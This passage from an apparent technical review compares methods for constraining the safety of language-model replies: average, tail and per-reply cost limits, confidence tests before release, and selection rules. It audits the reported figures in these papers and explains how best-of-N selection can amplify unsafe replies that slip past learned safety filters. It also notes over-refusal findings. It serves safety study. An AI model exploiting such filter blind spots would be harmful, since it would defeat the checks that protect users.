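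That last result means Safe RLHF must have fallen well short of its own optimum. A model that keeps every reply within the limit also keeps the average within it, so the best model under an average limit is at least as helpful as the best under a limit on every reply. The result is therefore consistent with the table, where stricter limits reduce helpfulness. However, the same cost model was used both to train RePO and to evaluate it here. GPT-4, working on partly different prompts, rated only 69 per cent of RePO's replies safe, against 46 per cent for Safe RLHF. RePO still ranked higher, but the level of safety was much lower than under the cost model.

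### A statistical test before release

Average limits also have a statistical weakness. Training estimates the average cost from a sample of prompts, so a model that appears to meet the limit may exceed it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with this by adding a test. Their method, high-confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), sets some prompts aside and trains a candidate model on the rest. The candidate then answers the $m$ held-out prompts, and the method calculates an upper confidence bound on its average cost:

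$$U=\bar c+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average cost of the $m$ replies and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those costs. The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, and is about 1.28 for a large sample when the permitted failure rate $\delta$ is 10 per cent. If $U$ is no higher than the limit $T$, the method returns the candidate model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model. Training uses a stricter limit with a similar margin, which makes the candidate more likely to pass.

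The method has a probability of at most $\delta$ of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds $T$. Such a model can pass only if $U$ falls below its true average, and the bound limits the probability of that to $\delta$. The guarantee holds only if the held-out prompts played no part in training, so a developer who retrains after each failure and reuses the same test prompts loses it.

The test makes the developer more confident about the average, but it doesn't make the average a better measure of safety. Suppose a reply is harmful if its cost is positive, and half of a model's replies have a cost of −10 and the other half have a cost of 9. The average is −0.5 and, with 4,000 test prompts, $U$ is about −0.31. The model passes at a limit of zero even though half of its replies are harmful.

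The guarantee also holds only if later prompts resemble the test prompts, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. As with LARA, zero has no special meaning on their cost scale.

In 30 trials with $\delta$ at 10 per cent, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 trials would be about 4 per cent, so the result supports the theorem. But every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show that the test can stop a bad model. In single runs at each of five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

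The extra margin did not seem to reduce helpfulness. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's reply more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55 times and less helpful 30 times. It judged HC-RLHF's reply less harmful 46 times and more harmful 29 times, but this difference is not quite large enough to rule out chance.

### Limiting the worst replies

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share $\varepsilon$ of outcomes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning in general, gives a constraint of the form

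$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(c)=\mathbb{E}\left[c \mid c\ge F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)\right]\le T,$$

where $F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$ is the cost at which the worst share begins. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, this is the ordinary average. As it shrinks towards zero, the measure approaches the worst case, a link that *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) also draws. A limit on the worst 5 per cent ensures that at most 5 per cent of replies exceed $T$. It is harder to check than an average, because a sample of 1,000 replies has only 50 in that tail.

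*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies CVaR to the reward, training a model to do better in its worst cases. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) keep cost separate from reward and aim to improve the whole cost distribution. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), starts from first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that for every cut-off, the new model is no more likely than the reference model to give a reply with a cost above it. A model that achieves this has an average cost no higher than the reference model's and a tail no worse, wherever the tail begins.

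Full dominance is hard to enforce, so RAD uses a looser constraint. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of a model's replies do not exceed, and let $w(q)$ be weights that average to one. The constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa.$$

In effect, the calculation sorts the costs of both models' replies, compares them rank by rank and adds up the improvements. RAD does this with a smoothed form of optimal transport, a standard way of comparing distributions, so that the result has a gradient to train on. The improvements can be weighted equally across the distribution, or all the weight can go on the worst tenth, which gives a version of CVaR. The other weightings fall in between.

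This constraint does not guarantee dominance, because it ignores the parts of the distribution where the new model is worse. Suppose costs fall by 12 for nine tenths of the distribution and rise by 30 in the worst tenth. With equal weights, the rise counts as zero and the total is 10.8, which satisfies the $\kappa$ of 10 used in the experiments. With all the weight on the worst tenth, the total is zero and the model fails the constraint.

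Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chosen risk measure falls by at least $\kappa$ minus the weighted amount by which the new model is worse. In the equal-weight example, the average falls by only 7.8. The researchers say this subtracted amount typically approaches zero as training converges, but they report only net differences between models, which can't confirm it.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of several weightings. They used their own cost model to measure the share of safe replies, and GPT-4o-mini to compare replies to HarmBench's harmful requests. By the cost model's measure, 93 per cent of Safe RLHF's replies were safe.

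| RAD weighting | Safe replies | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% | similar |
| Worst tenth only | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% | lower |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% | similar |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% | similar |

The power and exponential weightings cover the whole distribution but give more weight to higher costs. They look like the best compromise, since they did better than Safe RLHF on HarmBench without a clear loss of helpfulness. The version that counted only the worst tenth improved that tenth relative to Safe RLHF but had a higher average cost, so limiting only the tail may make the rest of the distribution worse.

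RAD also uses a different reinforcement-learning algorithm from Safe RLHF, so comparing RAD's own versions with each other is fairer than comparing RAD with Safe RLHF. The comparisons among RAD's versions also favour extra weight on the tail, although the equal-weight version's share of safe replies varied by about 5 percentage points between runs.

Tail limits require more of the cost model than average limits do. If the cost model learns only from comparisons, the overall level of each prompt's costs is arbitrary. Raising that level adds equally to both language models' average costs, so the difference between them doesn't change. But it can move replies into or out of the worst tenth, so the tail may partly reflect arbitrary differences between prompts.

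### A budget for each reply

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference Time*, try to keep every reply within its own budget without changing the model's weights. Their method, InferenceGuard, first appeared in 2025. It treats writing a reply as a series of decisions and keeps a running total of the safety budget that remains. Leaving aside a slight discount on later costs, the remaining budget after $t$ steps is

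$$z_t=d-\sum_{k=1}^{t}c_k,$$

where $d$ is the starting budget and $c_k$ the safety cost of step $k$. This total becomes part of the state, the information on which each decision depends. A finished reply that stays within budget gets a loss between 0 and $B$, with lower values for more helpful replies. A reply that spends the whole budget gets a large penalty $n$ instead, however helpful it is.

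A large enough penalty makes exceeding the budget very rare. Suppose some policy always stays within budget and has a loss of at most $B$. The best policy's expected loss is then also at most $B$. Since that policy incurs a penalty of $n$ each time it exceeds the budget, the probability that it does so is at most $B/n$. In Ji and colleagues' theorem, the penalty is infinite and this probability is zero, which is what "almost surely" means.

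Finding the best policy would require searching every possible text, so InferenceGuard approximates it. In the main setting, it generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, keeps the best quarter, extends those and repeats. One version adds a critic, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters that takes the model's internal activations as input. The critic predicts how helpful the finished reply will be and whether it will stay within budget, and the search penalises continuations predicted to exceed it.

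If no continuation is acceptable, the system tries again, blocking the tokens it already used at each position. After a second failure it continues with what it has, because it has no fallback reply. *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* (Tan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also bases safe decoding on risk accumulated over the whole reply.

Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts with Alpaca-7B and with Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained for safety. These results are from the 2025 version. A "budget rule" method gives replies over budget the large penalty, and a "multiplier" method subtracts a fixed multiple of their cost.

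| Method | Alpaca: within budget | Alpaca: reward | Beaver: within budget | Beaver: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 29.47% | 6.15 | 75.89% | 5.83 |
| Best-of-200, multiplier | 54.2% | 5.25 | 85.8% | 6.61 |
| Best-of-200, budget rule | 60.07% | 7.51 | 97.76% | 9.01 |
| Beam search, multiplier | 52.43% | 6.69 | 87.35% | 8.63 |
| Beam search, budget rule | 61.79% | 8.69 | 97.36% | 10.31 |
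| ARGS, cost model only | 81.6% | 0.19 | 98.4% | 0.01 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.14% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

On Alpaca, InferenceGuard with the critic kept 29 percentage points more replies within budget than ordinary beam search with the budget rule, but its reward was 1.88 lower. On Beaver, the difference in reward was only 0.04. A limit on every reply therefore lowers reward only slightly when the model can easily write replies that are both safe and helpful. Enforcing the limit does take a lot of computation. InferenceGuard with the critic took 71 seconds per reply on Alpaca and 39 on Beaver, compared with just over one second for the unmodified models.

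Best-of-200 with the budget rule is effectively a threshold rule without a fallback reply. It beat the multiplier on safety and reward for both models. The multiplier was fixed at 5 rather than calibrated, so the comparison isn't a fair test of LARA.

With 500 candidates on Alpaca, the average cost was misleading. The multiplier achieved a lower average than the budget rule (−1.27 against 0.42) but kept only 52 per cent of replies within budget, compared with 66 per cent for the budget rule. On about a third of prompts, Alpaca apparently produced no acceptable reply in 500 attempts. If the cost model scored a refusal as within budget, a fallback refusal would have brought both best-of-500 and InferenceGuard to 100 per cent, and InferenceGuard's advantage would then be that it refused less often.

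### What "almost surely" leaves out

The theorem applies to an optimal policy and covers the costs that a learned model assigns. On Alpaca, 9 per cent of replies went over budget, so the search falls short of that policy. On Beaver, 100 per cent of replies stayed within budget, but only according to the cost model that had helped to select them. Ji and colleagues report no human judgements of harm in these tests and leave jailbreaks to future work.

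An example from the InferenceGuard paper shows that keeping a reply within the safety budget can differ from helping the user. When a user asked how to take drugs without becoming addicted, the unmodified Beaver model recommended small amounts, a controlled setting and a licensed counsellor. InferenceGuard replied that the most effective way was not to use drugs at all. Someone who works with drug users might reasonably prefer the first reply.

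### Which harms suit which limit

An average limit suits frequent, minor harms that add up, such as rude replies or slightly careless advice. It could also handle severe harms if costs reflected the real damage, because help with a biological weapon would then have a cost too high for any realistic number of harmless replies to offset. Learned costs don't reflect the damage this accurately. Comparisons teach a cost model that one reply is worse than another, but not that it is a million times worse, and a guard model's probability of harm doesn't measure severity.

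Average limits also give little protection against an attacker, who can keep sending the prompts on which the model fails. Even if nearly every reply to the attacker were harmful, the average over ordinary traffic would hardly change. A separate limit for each prompt, as in Safety Game, at least prevents other people's harmless questions from offsetting those replies.

Tail limits are useful when severity varies widely and the developer has enough data to measure the worst cases. Chittepu and colleagues suggest weighting the tail heavily in medical or legal products and accepting more risk in a general assistant. But a limit on the worst 1 per cent of replies offers little protection against a disaster that happens once in a million replies.

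A limit on every reply is the safest choice for irreversible harms. But it rules out any answer that even slightly exceeds the limit, however useful, so a developer should apply it to as few subjects as possible. Anthropic's classifiers follow this approach by screening mainly for help with weapons.

A developer could set a strict limit on a few subjects and an average or tail limit on the rest, then test the whole system before release. The idea behind HC-RLHF's test also works for the share of replies that people label harmful, if an exact bound for proportions replaces the t-test. If people found no harmful replies to 3,000 held-out prompts, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that the true share was below 0.1 per cent for similar prompts. That result would be much easier to interpret than a bound on the average learned cost, but people would have to judge another 3,000 replies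 for each new model.

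## Does the linear program beat a threshold?

If Safety Game's linear program must choose a single reply instead of randomising between several, it becomes a threshold rule whose cut-off, $s_0+T$, depends on the fallback's risk score, $s_0$. The program can therefore be more helpful than that rule on a prompt only by randomising, which means sometimes sending a reply above the cut-off. In the four-reply example, the even mixture raises average helpfulness from 0.40 to 0.55, but half of the replies sent have a risk of 0.15, above the budget of 0.10, and the other half have a risk of 0.05.

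A threshold rule can mix replies too. If the system tosses a coin to set its cut-off at 0.05 or 0.15, it sends the same two replies equally often and also averages 0.55. This works for any list of candidates. Each reply in an optimal mixture is at least as helpful as every candidate of equal or lower risk, since otherwise the program could swap in the better candidate and stay within the risk budget. A cut-off set at that reply's own risk therefore selects it, or one just as good. A threshold can select any reply the program would use, but the program also works out the best pair of cut-offs, and the odds of using each, for every prompt.

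### The argument for limiting average risk

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh defend mixing by arguing that the limit should apply to the risk of the whole mixture. A filter with a cut-off of 0.10 rejects a useful reply that has a 0.15 probability of being unsafe, but the linear program can keep it if the rest of the mixture is safe enough.

There is a reasonable case for this. Suppose 1,000 people send the borderline prompt and the risk figures are true probabilities of harm. The even mixture then causes about 100 more harmful outcomes than refusing everyone would, the same number as giving everyone a reply that adds 0.10 to the risk. A developer who cares only about total harm has no reason to prefer one to the other.

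But that developer has no reason to budget for each prompt separately either. The table below compares rules for two equally common kinds of request, which the system can only answer or refuse. The figures are hypothetical, and every rule has an average risk of 0.10.

| First request: gain, risk | Second request: gain, risk | Linear program | Threshold | Single price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.15 | 1.0, 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
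| 0.2, 0.15 | 0.9, 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

In the first row, the program gives each request its own risk budget of 0.10, so it answers the safer request with probability 2/3 and the riskier one with probability 1/6. The threshold always answers the safer request and answers the riskier one with probability 1/12, which is more helpful overall. In the second row, the program does better because answering the safer request helps very little, and the threshold uses most of its budget on it. At equal average risk, the program can therefore do better or worse than a threshold. Applying the same penalty per unit of risk to every request, as in LARA, is at least as good as both.

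A developer who wants to limit the risk of every reply should use a threshold. The program suits a developer who wants to cap the harm from each prompt but accepts that people who send the same prompt may get different replies at random. That could make sense if, say, people asking about a particular drug deserved the same protection as everyone else. The program is therefore useful in fewer cases than the argument about total risk implies.

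Pandit and colleagues moved in the opposite direction when they adapted their fixed penalty to choosing among N replies. In training, they penalise the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. For selection, they penalise the average of each reply's excess, which is never smaller. In the four-reply example, the even mixture has no penalty under the training version, but its excess under the selection version is 0.025 because half of its replies are 0.05 over the limit. They chose the selection version because it is more conservative and because the training version is impractical to estimate from only a sample of replies.

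### A test with identical risk scores

The ICML version of Safety Game includes a direct comparison on the 440 unsafe requests from *SORRY-Bench* (2024). Nguyen and Tran-Thanh scored all 16 replies to each request with Llama Guard 3 and gave the same scores to three selection rules:

- The safest-reply rule picks the reply that Llama Guard considers least likely to be unsafe.
- The threshold rule discards replies with an unsafe probability above 0.5, Llama Guard's default, and picks the most helpful of the rest.
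- The linear program uses the logarithms of the unsafe probabilities, with a budget of −2.

The safe count below is the number of requests for which the rule selected a reply that people labelled safe. A judge model rated the quality of those replies from 1 to 3.

| Rule | Fulfilment rate | Safe count | Refusal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest reply | 0.157 | 436 | 1.989 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0.180 | 284 | 2.021 |
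| Linear program | 0.155 | 419 | 2.107 |

This experiment suits the question because only the decision rule changes. The program beats the threshold on all three measures. But a default cut-off is easy to beat, so Nguyen and Tran-Thanh also tried six others. The last column here, included as a check on their figures, gives the share of the 440 requests for which the rule did not select a safe reply.

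| Cut-off | Fulfilment rate | Safe count | Share without a safe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 392 | 0.109 |
| 0.2 | 0.135 | 313 | 0.289 |
| 0.3 | 0.152 | 292 | 0.336 |
| 0.4 | 0.161 | 286 | 0.350 |
| 0.5 | 0.180 | 284 | 0.355 |
| 0.7 | 0.190 | 255 | 0.420 |
| 0.9 | 0.220 | 226 | 0.486 |

They also ran the program with 12 budgets, including these seven:

| Budget | Fulfilment rate | Safe count | Share without a safe reply | Refusal quality |
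|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.009 | 436 | 0.009 | 1.982 |
| −5 | 0.011 | 436 | 0.009 | 2.005 |
| −2 | 0.155 | 419 | 0.048 | 2.107 |
| −1 | 0.272 | 365 | 0.170 | 2.060 |
| 0 | 0.397 | 262 | 0.405 | 1.950 |
| 1 | 0.503 | 170 | 0.614 | not measured |
| 5 | 0.725 | 121 | 0.725 | not measured |

These results don't support either conclusion that Nguyen and Tran-Thanh draw from them: that the program's safe count of 419 is "structurally unreachable" for a threshold, and that the program "strictly dominates threshold-based alternatives".

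### The 81 extra safe replies

The main evidence for the claims is the linear program's lead of 81 safe replies over the strictest threshold. According to the paper's text, the program selected a safe reply for 419 requests and the threshold for 338. The paper's table lists 392 for the threshold, which would reduce the lead to 27. The table also gives the threshold a lower fulfilment rate, 0.109 against 0.155, so on those figures each rule does better on one measure. The ICML version, which seems to be the latest, contains both the 338 and the 392.

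It is hard to tell which count is right. A count of 392 fits the fulfilment rate beside it, since the remaining 48 requests are 10.9 per cent of 440. However, 338 fits the trend in the other rows better, and the lead given in the text is based on it. But 338 safe selections leave 102 requests, and according to the text the threshold selected a harmful reply on 81. These figures agree only if the filter left nothing to select on the other 21.

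The explanation for the lead has a separate problem. The paper reports that safe replies were available for all 81 requests, but Llama Guard scored them above 0.1. In 55 cases the score was between 0.1 and 0.5, where its classification was uncertain. The linear program is supposed to recover these replies because it limits the average score.

Raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.5 also lets in all the borderline replies between those values, yet the safe count falls to 284. Evidently some of these replies are harmful but score well for helpfulness, and the threshold rule often picks them instead of safe ones. Access to borderline replies therefore can't by itself explain how the linear program reached 419.

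### Rates that do not match the counts

When a rule returns one reply per request, its fulfilment rate should equal the share of requests for which it does not select a safe reply. For the threshold rule, these two rates match only at a cut-off of 0.1. At 0.5, the rule did not select a safe reply for 156 requests, or 35.5 per cent, but its reported fulfilment rate is 18.0 per cent.

The gap between the two grows from zero at a cut-off of 0.1 to the equivalent of 117 requests at 0.9. If the gap arose because the filter sometimes rejected all 16 replies and the system sent nothing, it should shrink as the cut-off rose, because that would happen less often.

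A more likely explanation is that the threshold's fulfilment rate was calculated from all the replies that passed the filter, not from the one the rule selected. Llama Guard's default cut-off passed 4,952 of the 7,040 replies, and people had labelled 903 of those (18.2 per cent) as harmful, which is almost exactly the reported rate. If so, the threshold's real fulfilment rate at 0.5 was about twice as high, and the test understates the program's lead there. The agreement at 0.1 would also mean little, and 338 would be the more believable count.

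The safest-reply rule has a similar mismatch. Its 436 safe replies leave only four requests without one, which implies a rate of 0.009, not the reported 0.157. The linear program with its strictest budget also gives 436 safe replies, and its reported rate is 0.009, so the two rules probably chose nearly the same replies.

A difference is expected for the linear program because the fulfilment rate covers the whole mixture, while the safe count covers one reply per request, presumably the one with the most weight. With a budget of −2, the most heavily weighted reply was harmful for 21 requests. A system that sampled from the mixture would give harmful help on about 68 requests, leaving an expected safe count of 372.

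The program's two headline results are for different systems. The 419 is for one that always sends the reply with the most weight, and the 0.155 is for one that draws a reply at random. A threshold at 0.1 does better than the second system on both measures if the threshold's safe count was 392, but worse on both if that count was 338 and the rest of its selections were harmful.

### A budget below zero

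Safety Game defines the budget as zero or more. With a negative budget, the mixture must be safer than the fallback. At −2, the geometric mean of its unsafe probability must be about 7.4 times lower than the fallback's. The fallback alone doesn't meet this requirement, so the program is no longer guaranteed to have a solution.

It isn't clear that the experiment used the budget in this way. If −2 limited the average logarithm directly, without subtracting the fallback's score, it would correspond to a sensible cut-off of about 0.135. But the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so every budget from 0 upwards would then give the same result, whereas the reported results change a great deal between budgets of 0 and 5.

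Measuring from the fallback doesn't fit the results either. A budget of −5 would require replies about 150 times less likely to be unsafe than the fallback. In the paper, Llama Guard's scores on these replies range from 0.01 to 0.97, so none could be more than 100 times less likely to be unsafe than the fallback, whatever the fallback's score. The system should therefore have refused all 440 requests with the fixed fallback. Instead it selected a few harmful replies, and its refusals were much better than the one-line fallback. The code presumably does something the paper doesn't describe when no mixture meets the budget.

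A budget of −2 is also hard to defend on the paper's own results. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh prefer it because refusal quality peaks there. Compared with a budget of −5, it raises quality by only 0.10 on a three-point scale, but it also raises the fulfilment rate from 1.1 to 15.5 per cent, which is about 63 more harmful replies.

### Stricter cut-offs and what counts as safe

The threshold results stop at a cut-off of 0.1, although many of the program's best safety results come from much stricter settings. With a cut-off of zero, a threshold that sends the lowest-scoring reply when none passes becomes the safest-reply rule, which has a safe count of 436. If it sends the fallback instead, it refuses all 440 requests, for a safe count of 440. Both counts are above the program's 419, so a strict enough threshold can also reach that level of safety.

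It is still unclear how good a threshold's refusals would be at cut-offs such as 0.05 or 0.02. Such settings are realistic. In their main experiments, Wachi and colleagues filtered with the same version of Llama Guard and required a safety score of at least 0.95, which corresponds to a cut-off of 0.05.

Stricter cut-offs look better here partly because every request in the test is unsafe. A system that always refused would have a perfect fulfilment rate and a perfect safe count, so only the quality rating measures usefulness. That rating is averaged only over the requests for which a rule selected a safe reply, 419 for the program and 284 for the threshold. The paper gives no margin of error for the difference of 0.086 between the two averages.

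Some of these replies are refusals only in a loose sense. *SORRY-Bench* counts any reply without substantial harmful help as a refusal, including nonsense and replies that merely repeat the request. Half of the 16 replies were to requests that researchers had translated, encoded or rewritten to be more persuasive. A garbled reply to an encoded request therefore counts as safe.

In their summary for general readers, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh write that the method keeps "safe, useful answers" that a pass/fail filter would reject. But this experiment can show only that a rule selected better refusals, because it contains no harmless requests for which a useful answer could be the right choice.

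### Ordinary and borderline requests

A second experiment does include such requests. It uses 50 ordinary tasks from AlpacaEval and 50 borderline questions about medicine, money, computer security and law. GPT-OSS-20B replied to each one four times, with a different instruction each time: be helpful with caveats, be as detailed as possible, be cautious, or be brief. Llama Guard scored the replies for risk, and a small Llama model rated their helpfulness from 1 to 3.

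The threshold rule used a cut-off of 0.1, and the linear program used a budget of −2. The third rule, best-of-N, ignored risk. A judge model compared each selected reply with a reference reply to calculate the win rate.

| Rule | Ordinary: win rate | Ordinary: unsafe probability | Borderline: win rate | Borderline: unsafe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 97% | 0.0145 | 98% | 0.040 |
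| Threshold | 95% | 0.0099 | 96% | 0.021 |
| Linear program | 93% | 0.0036 | 97% | 0.031 |

On borderline questions, the program's replies won more often, but the threshold's had lower risk scores. On ordinary tasks, the program had the lowest win rate and the lowest risk. It also sent the fallback on three of the 100 requests where best-of-N gave a real answer, which the other rules never did.

These differences are tiny. Each group has 50 requests, so the program's one-point lead on borderline questions amounts to half a request, presumably a tie, and its two-point deficit on ordinary tasks amounts to one request. The difference of three fallbacks to none is a more worrying sign of over-refusal, but it could easily be chance (an exact paired test gives a p-value of 0.25).

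The threshold rarely rejected a reply in this experiment, because most replies had unsafe probabilities between 0.001 and 0.04, well below the cut-off. On ordinary tasks, rejecting a single reply with a score of about 0.24 would explain the whole difference in average risk between the threshold and best-of-N. The risk figures also come from the same Llama Guard scores that the rules used to select replies, so they are not independent evidence of safety.

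Nguyen and Tran-Thanh conclude that the program's advantage grows as the candidate replies differ more in risk. That agrees with the theory, since mixing replies helps only when a more helpful reply exceeds the risk cap. Testing this conclusion would require harmless and borderline requests whose candidate replies vary much more in risk than these did.

### Other comparisons

No independent group seems to have repeated the Llama Guard comparison or otherwise compared a per-prompt linear program with a tuned threshold. Wachi and colleagues tested a threshold but no linear program. The closest comparison is Ji and colleagues' best-of-200 test, in which a rule much like a threshold beat an uncalibrated penalty.

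Linear programs have a stronger justification in the related problem of choosing among sampled replies. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes Best-of-Nash, which samples N replies and uses a preference model to estimate how often people would prefer each one to each of the others. A linear program then finds the mixture of replies whose lowest win rate against any single reply is as high as possible.

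Mixing is useful there because group preferences can be circular. Suppose people prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 70 per cent to 30. Any single reply loses to one of the others 70 per cent of the time, while an even mixture of all three wins half the time against each. Separate scores for each reply can't represent this circle, so a threshold on them can't give the same protection. Safety Game gives every reply one helpfulness score and one risk score, so circular preferences don't arise in it.

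Hosseini and colleagues report that their methods do much better than the starting model and match fine-tuned models on one of three datasets. Because they set no limit on risk, their results are evidence for mixing when preferences conflict, but not for mixing to allocate a risk budget.

### How to test the rules fairly

Wachi and colleagues generated 256 replies to each of 893 adversarial prompts and applied every selection rule to the same replies. They used 179 prompts for calibration and the other 714 for testing. Llama Guard filtered the replies, and a separate classifier judged whether the selected reply was harmful. They also tested a rule that picks at random from the replies that pass the filter, which separates the effect of filtering from the effect of choosing the most helpful reply that passes.

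A fair comparison would also need harmless and borderline prompts, in stated proportions, and useful candidates that carry some risk. Every rule would need the same fallback. Researchers would tune each rule on the calibration prompts to reach the same rate of harmful replies, say 1 per cent, and then compare helpfulness and over-refusal on new prompts. Repeating this at several target rates would show whether one rule is better at all of them or only at some.

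Researchers should test two versions of the linear program, one that samples a reply from its mixture and one that always sends the reply with the most weight. They should test each version with ordinary probabilities as well as with logarithms, because averaging logarithms can hide a dangerous reply. If every candidate reply were labelled, they could calculate the mixture's harm exactly by adding up the weights on the harmful replies.

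The test should also compare the linear program with a threshold that has a random cut-off, and with a rule that weighs harm against helpfulness at the same rate on every prompt. At equal average risk, the fixed-rate rule should be at least as helpful as the program. But the program is meant to limit risk on each prompt, so the test should report how often each rule exceeds the budget on individual prompts, and how much harm a user can obtain by asking several times.

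The choice of judge also matters. *SORRY-Bench* compared automated judges with human labels on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and zero is no better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, which Wachi and colleagues used, scored 52.5, while a small Mistral model fine-tuned on human labels scored 81.0. People should still check a sample, especially where the rules choose different replies.

Such a test needs far more than 100 prompts. If exactly one of the two rules sends a harmful reply on 10 per cent of prompts, the test needs about 2,000 prompts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference in their overall rates of harmful replies.

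A smaller check could come first, since Nguyen and Tran-Thanh already have Llama Guard scores for all 7,040 replies in their main comparison. Applying the threshold to those scores at cut-offs of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, with the fallback wherever no reply passes, would take minutes. Rating the quality of the selected refusals would take a little longer.

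## What happens when the safety and helpfulness scores are wrong

Thresholds, penalties and linear programs depend entirely on their input scores, which contain many errors. In the SORRY-Bench comparison, Llama Guard's default cut-off passed 42 per cent of the replies that people had labelled harmful. The harm from such errors depends on which of the remaining replies the system then picks.

Wachi and colleagues use the term safety hacking for cases where the selected reply passes the learned safety filter but is unsafe. They divide the problem into contamination and amplification. Contamination is the share of unsafe replies among those that pass the filter. If that share is 2 per cent, a system that picks at random from the replies that pass will send an unsafe one 2 per cent of the time. Amplification is any increase above that rate caused by picking the most helpful reply instead of a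 random one.

### How a rare failure becomes likely

Choose any helpfulness score $t$. For a single sampled reply, let $u$ be the probability that it is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above $t$, and let $a$ be the same probability for a safe reply. If the system draws $N$ independent replies and sends the highest-scoring survivor, then

$$P(\text{unsafe reply sent})\ \ge\ (1-a)^N-(1-a-u)^N.$$

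The first term is the probability that no safe survivor scores above $t$. The second is the probability that no survivor, safe or unsafe, scores above $t$. The difference is the probability that at least one unsafe survivor scores above $t$ and no safe one does, in which case the system must send an unsafe reply. A matching upper bound uses the opposite case.

Suppose that 1 per cent of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe reply. Then $a=0$ and $u=0.01$, and the chance of sending an unsafe reply is about 63 per cent at $N=100$ and 99 per cent at $N=500$. Even if one sample in 1,000 is a safe reply that also scores above $t$, the chance at $N=100$ is at least 57 per cent.

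The danger is smaller at smaller $N$, because the system can send an unsafe reply only if it has drawn one. Drawing $N$ replies can therefore multiply the risk by at most $N$. If each reply has a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of the 20 candidates LARA used is unsafe is 18 per cent.

As $N$ grows, the outcome depends on whether the safe or unsafe replies that pass the filter have more of the very highest scores. If the unsafe ones do, the chance of sending one approaches certainty. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when both scoring models are almost perfect on average. In their construction, the filter wrongly passes one rare unsafe reply and the reward model slightly overrates it. The rarer that reply is, the smaller the average errors are, but with a large enough $N$ it is still almost certain to be sent. If it appears on average once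 in 10,000 samples, drawing about 46,000 samples gives a 99 per cent chance of sending it.

### Two reward models, opposite results

Wachi and colleagues measured the effect using 256 replies from Qwen2.5-7B to each of their 714 test prompts. The main test used Llama Guard 3 as the filter, the HarmBench classifier as the judge, and Beaver, from the Safe RLHF project, as the reward model. They then replaced Beaver with a newer model, Skywork, and in a separate test replaced Llama Guard with another guard model, ShieldGemma.

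The percentages below leave out cases where no reply passed the filter. The last two columns split the failures at $N=256$ by whether a safe reply had also passed.

| Filter and reward model | Unsafe, N = 1 | Unsafe, N = 256 | No safe reply passed | Unsafe reply outscored safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
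| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With Beaver, nearly all the failures at $N=256$ occurred on prompts where a safe reply was available. As $N$ grew, the selected replies' reward scores rose, but GPT-5-mini, which judged safety and usefulness together, rated them lower.

Replacing Beaver with Skywork as the helpfulness model halved the failure rate at $N=256$, with the same replies and the same filter. One likely reason is that Beaver learned from rankings of helpfulness alone, in which a detailed answer to a dangerous question can rightly rank first. Keeping the two scores separate, as most of these methods do, may therefore make amplification worse. The result also shows that changing only the helpfulness model can change the system's safety.

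The increase with Beaver is real but far smaller than in the 1 per cent case. The HarmBench classifier agreed only moderately with people in SORRY-Bench's tests. If it wrongly flags detailed replies and Beaver favours detail, some of the measured failures are classifier errors. Leaving out refusals, however, understates the increase. With ShieldGemma, the share of prompts on which no reply passed fell from 14 per cent to 1 per cent as $N$ grew, so unsafe replies rose from roughly 10 per cent of all prompts to 15.

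### Regularised selection

Wachi and colleagues' alternative, constrained pessimistic sampling, keeps the filter but no longer always sends the top-scoring survivor. It clips the rewards to a fixed range and gives survivor $i$, with reward $r_i$, the weight

$$w_i=\max\left(\frac{r_i-\ell}{\beta},\,0\right),$$

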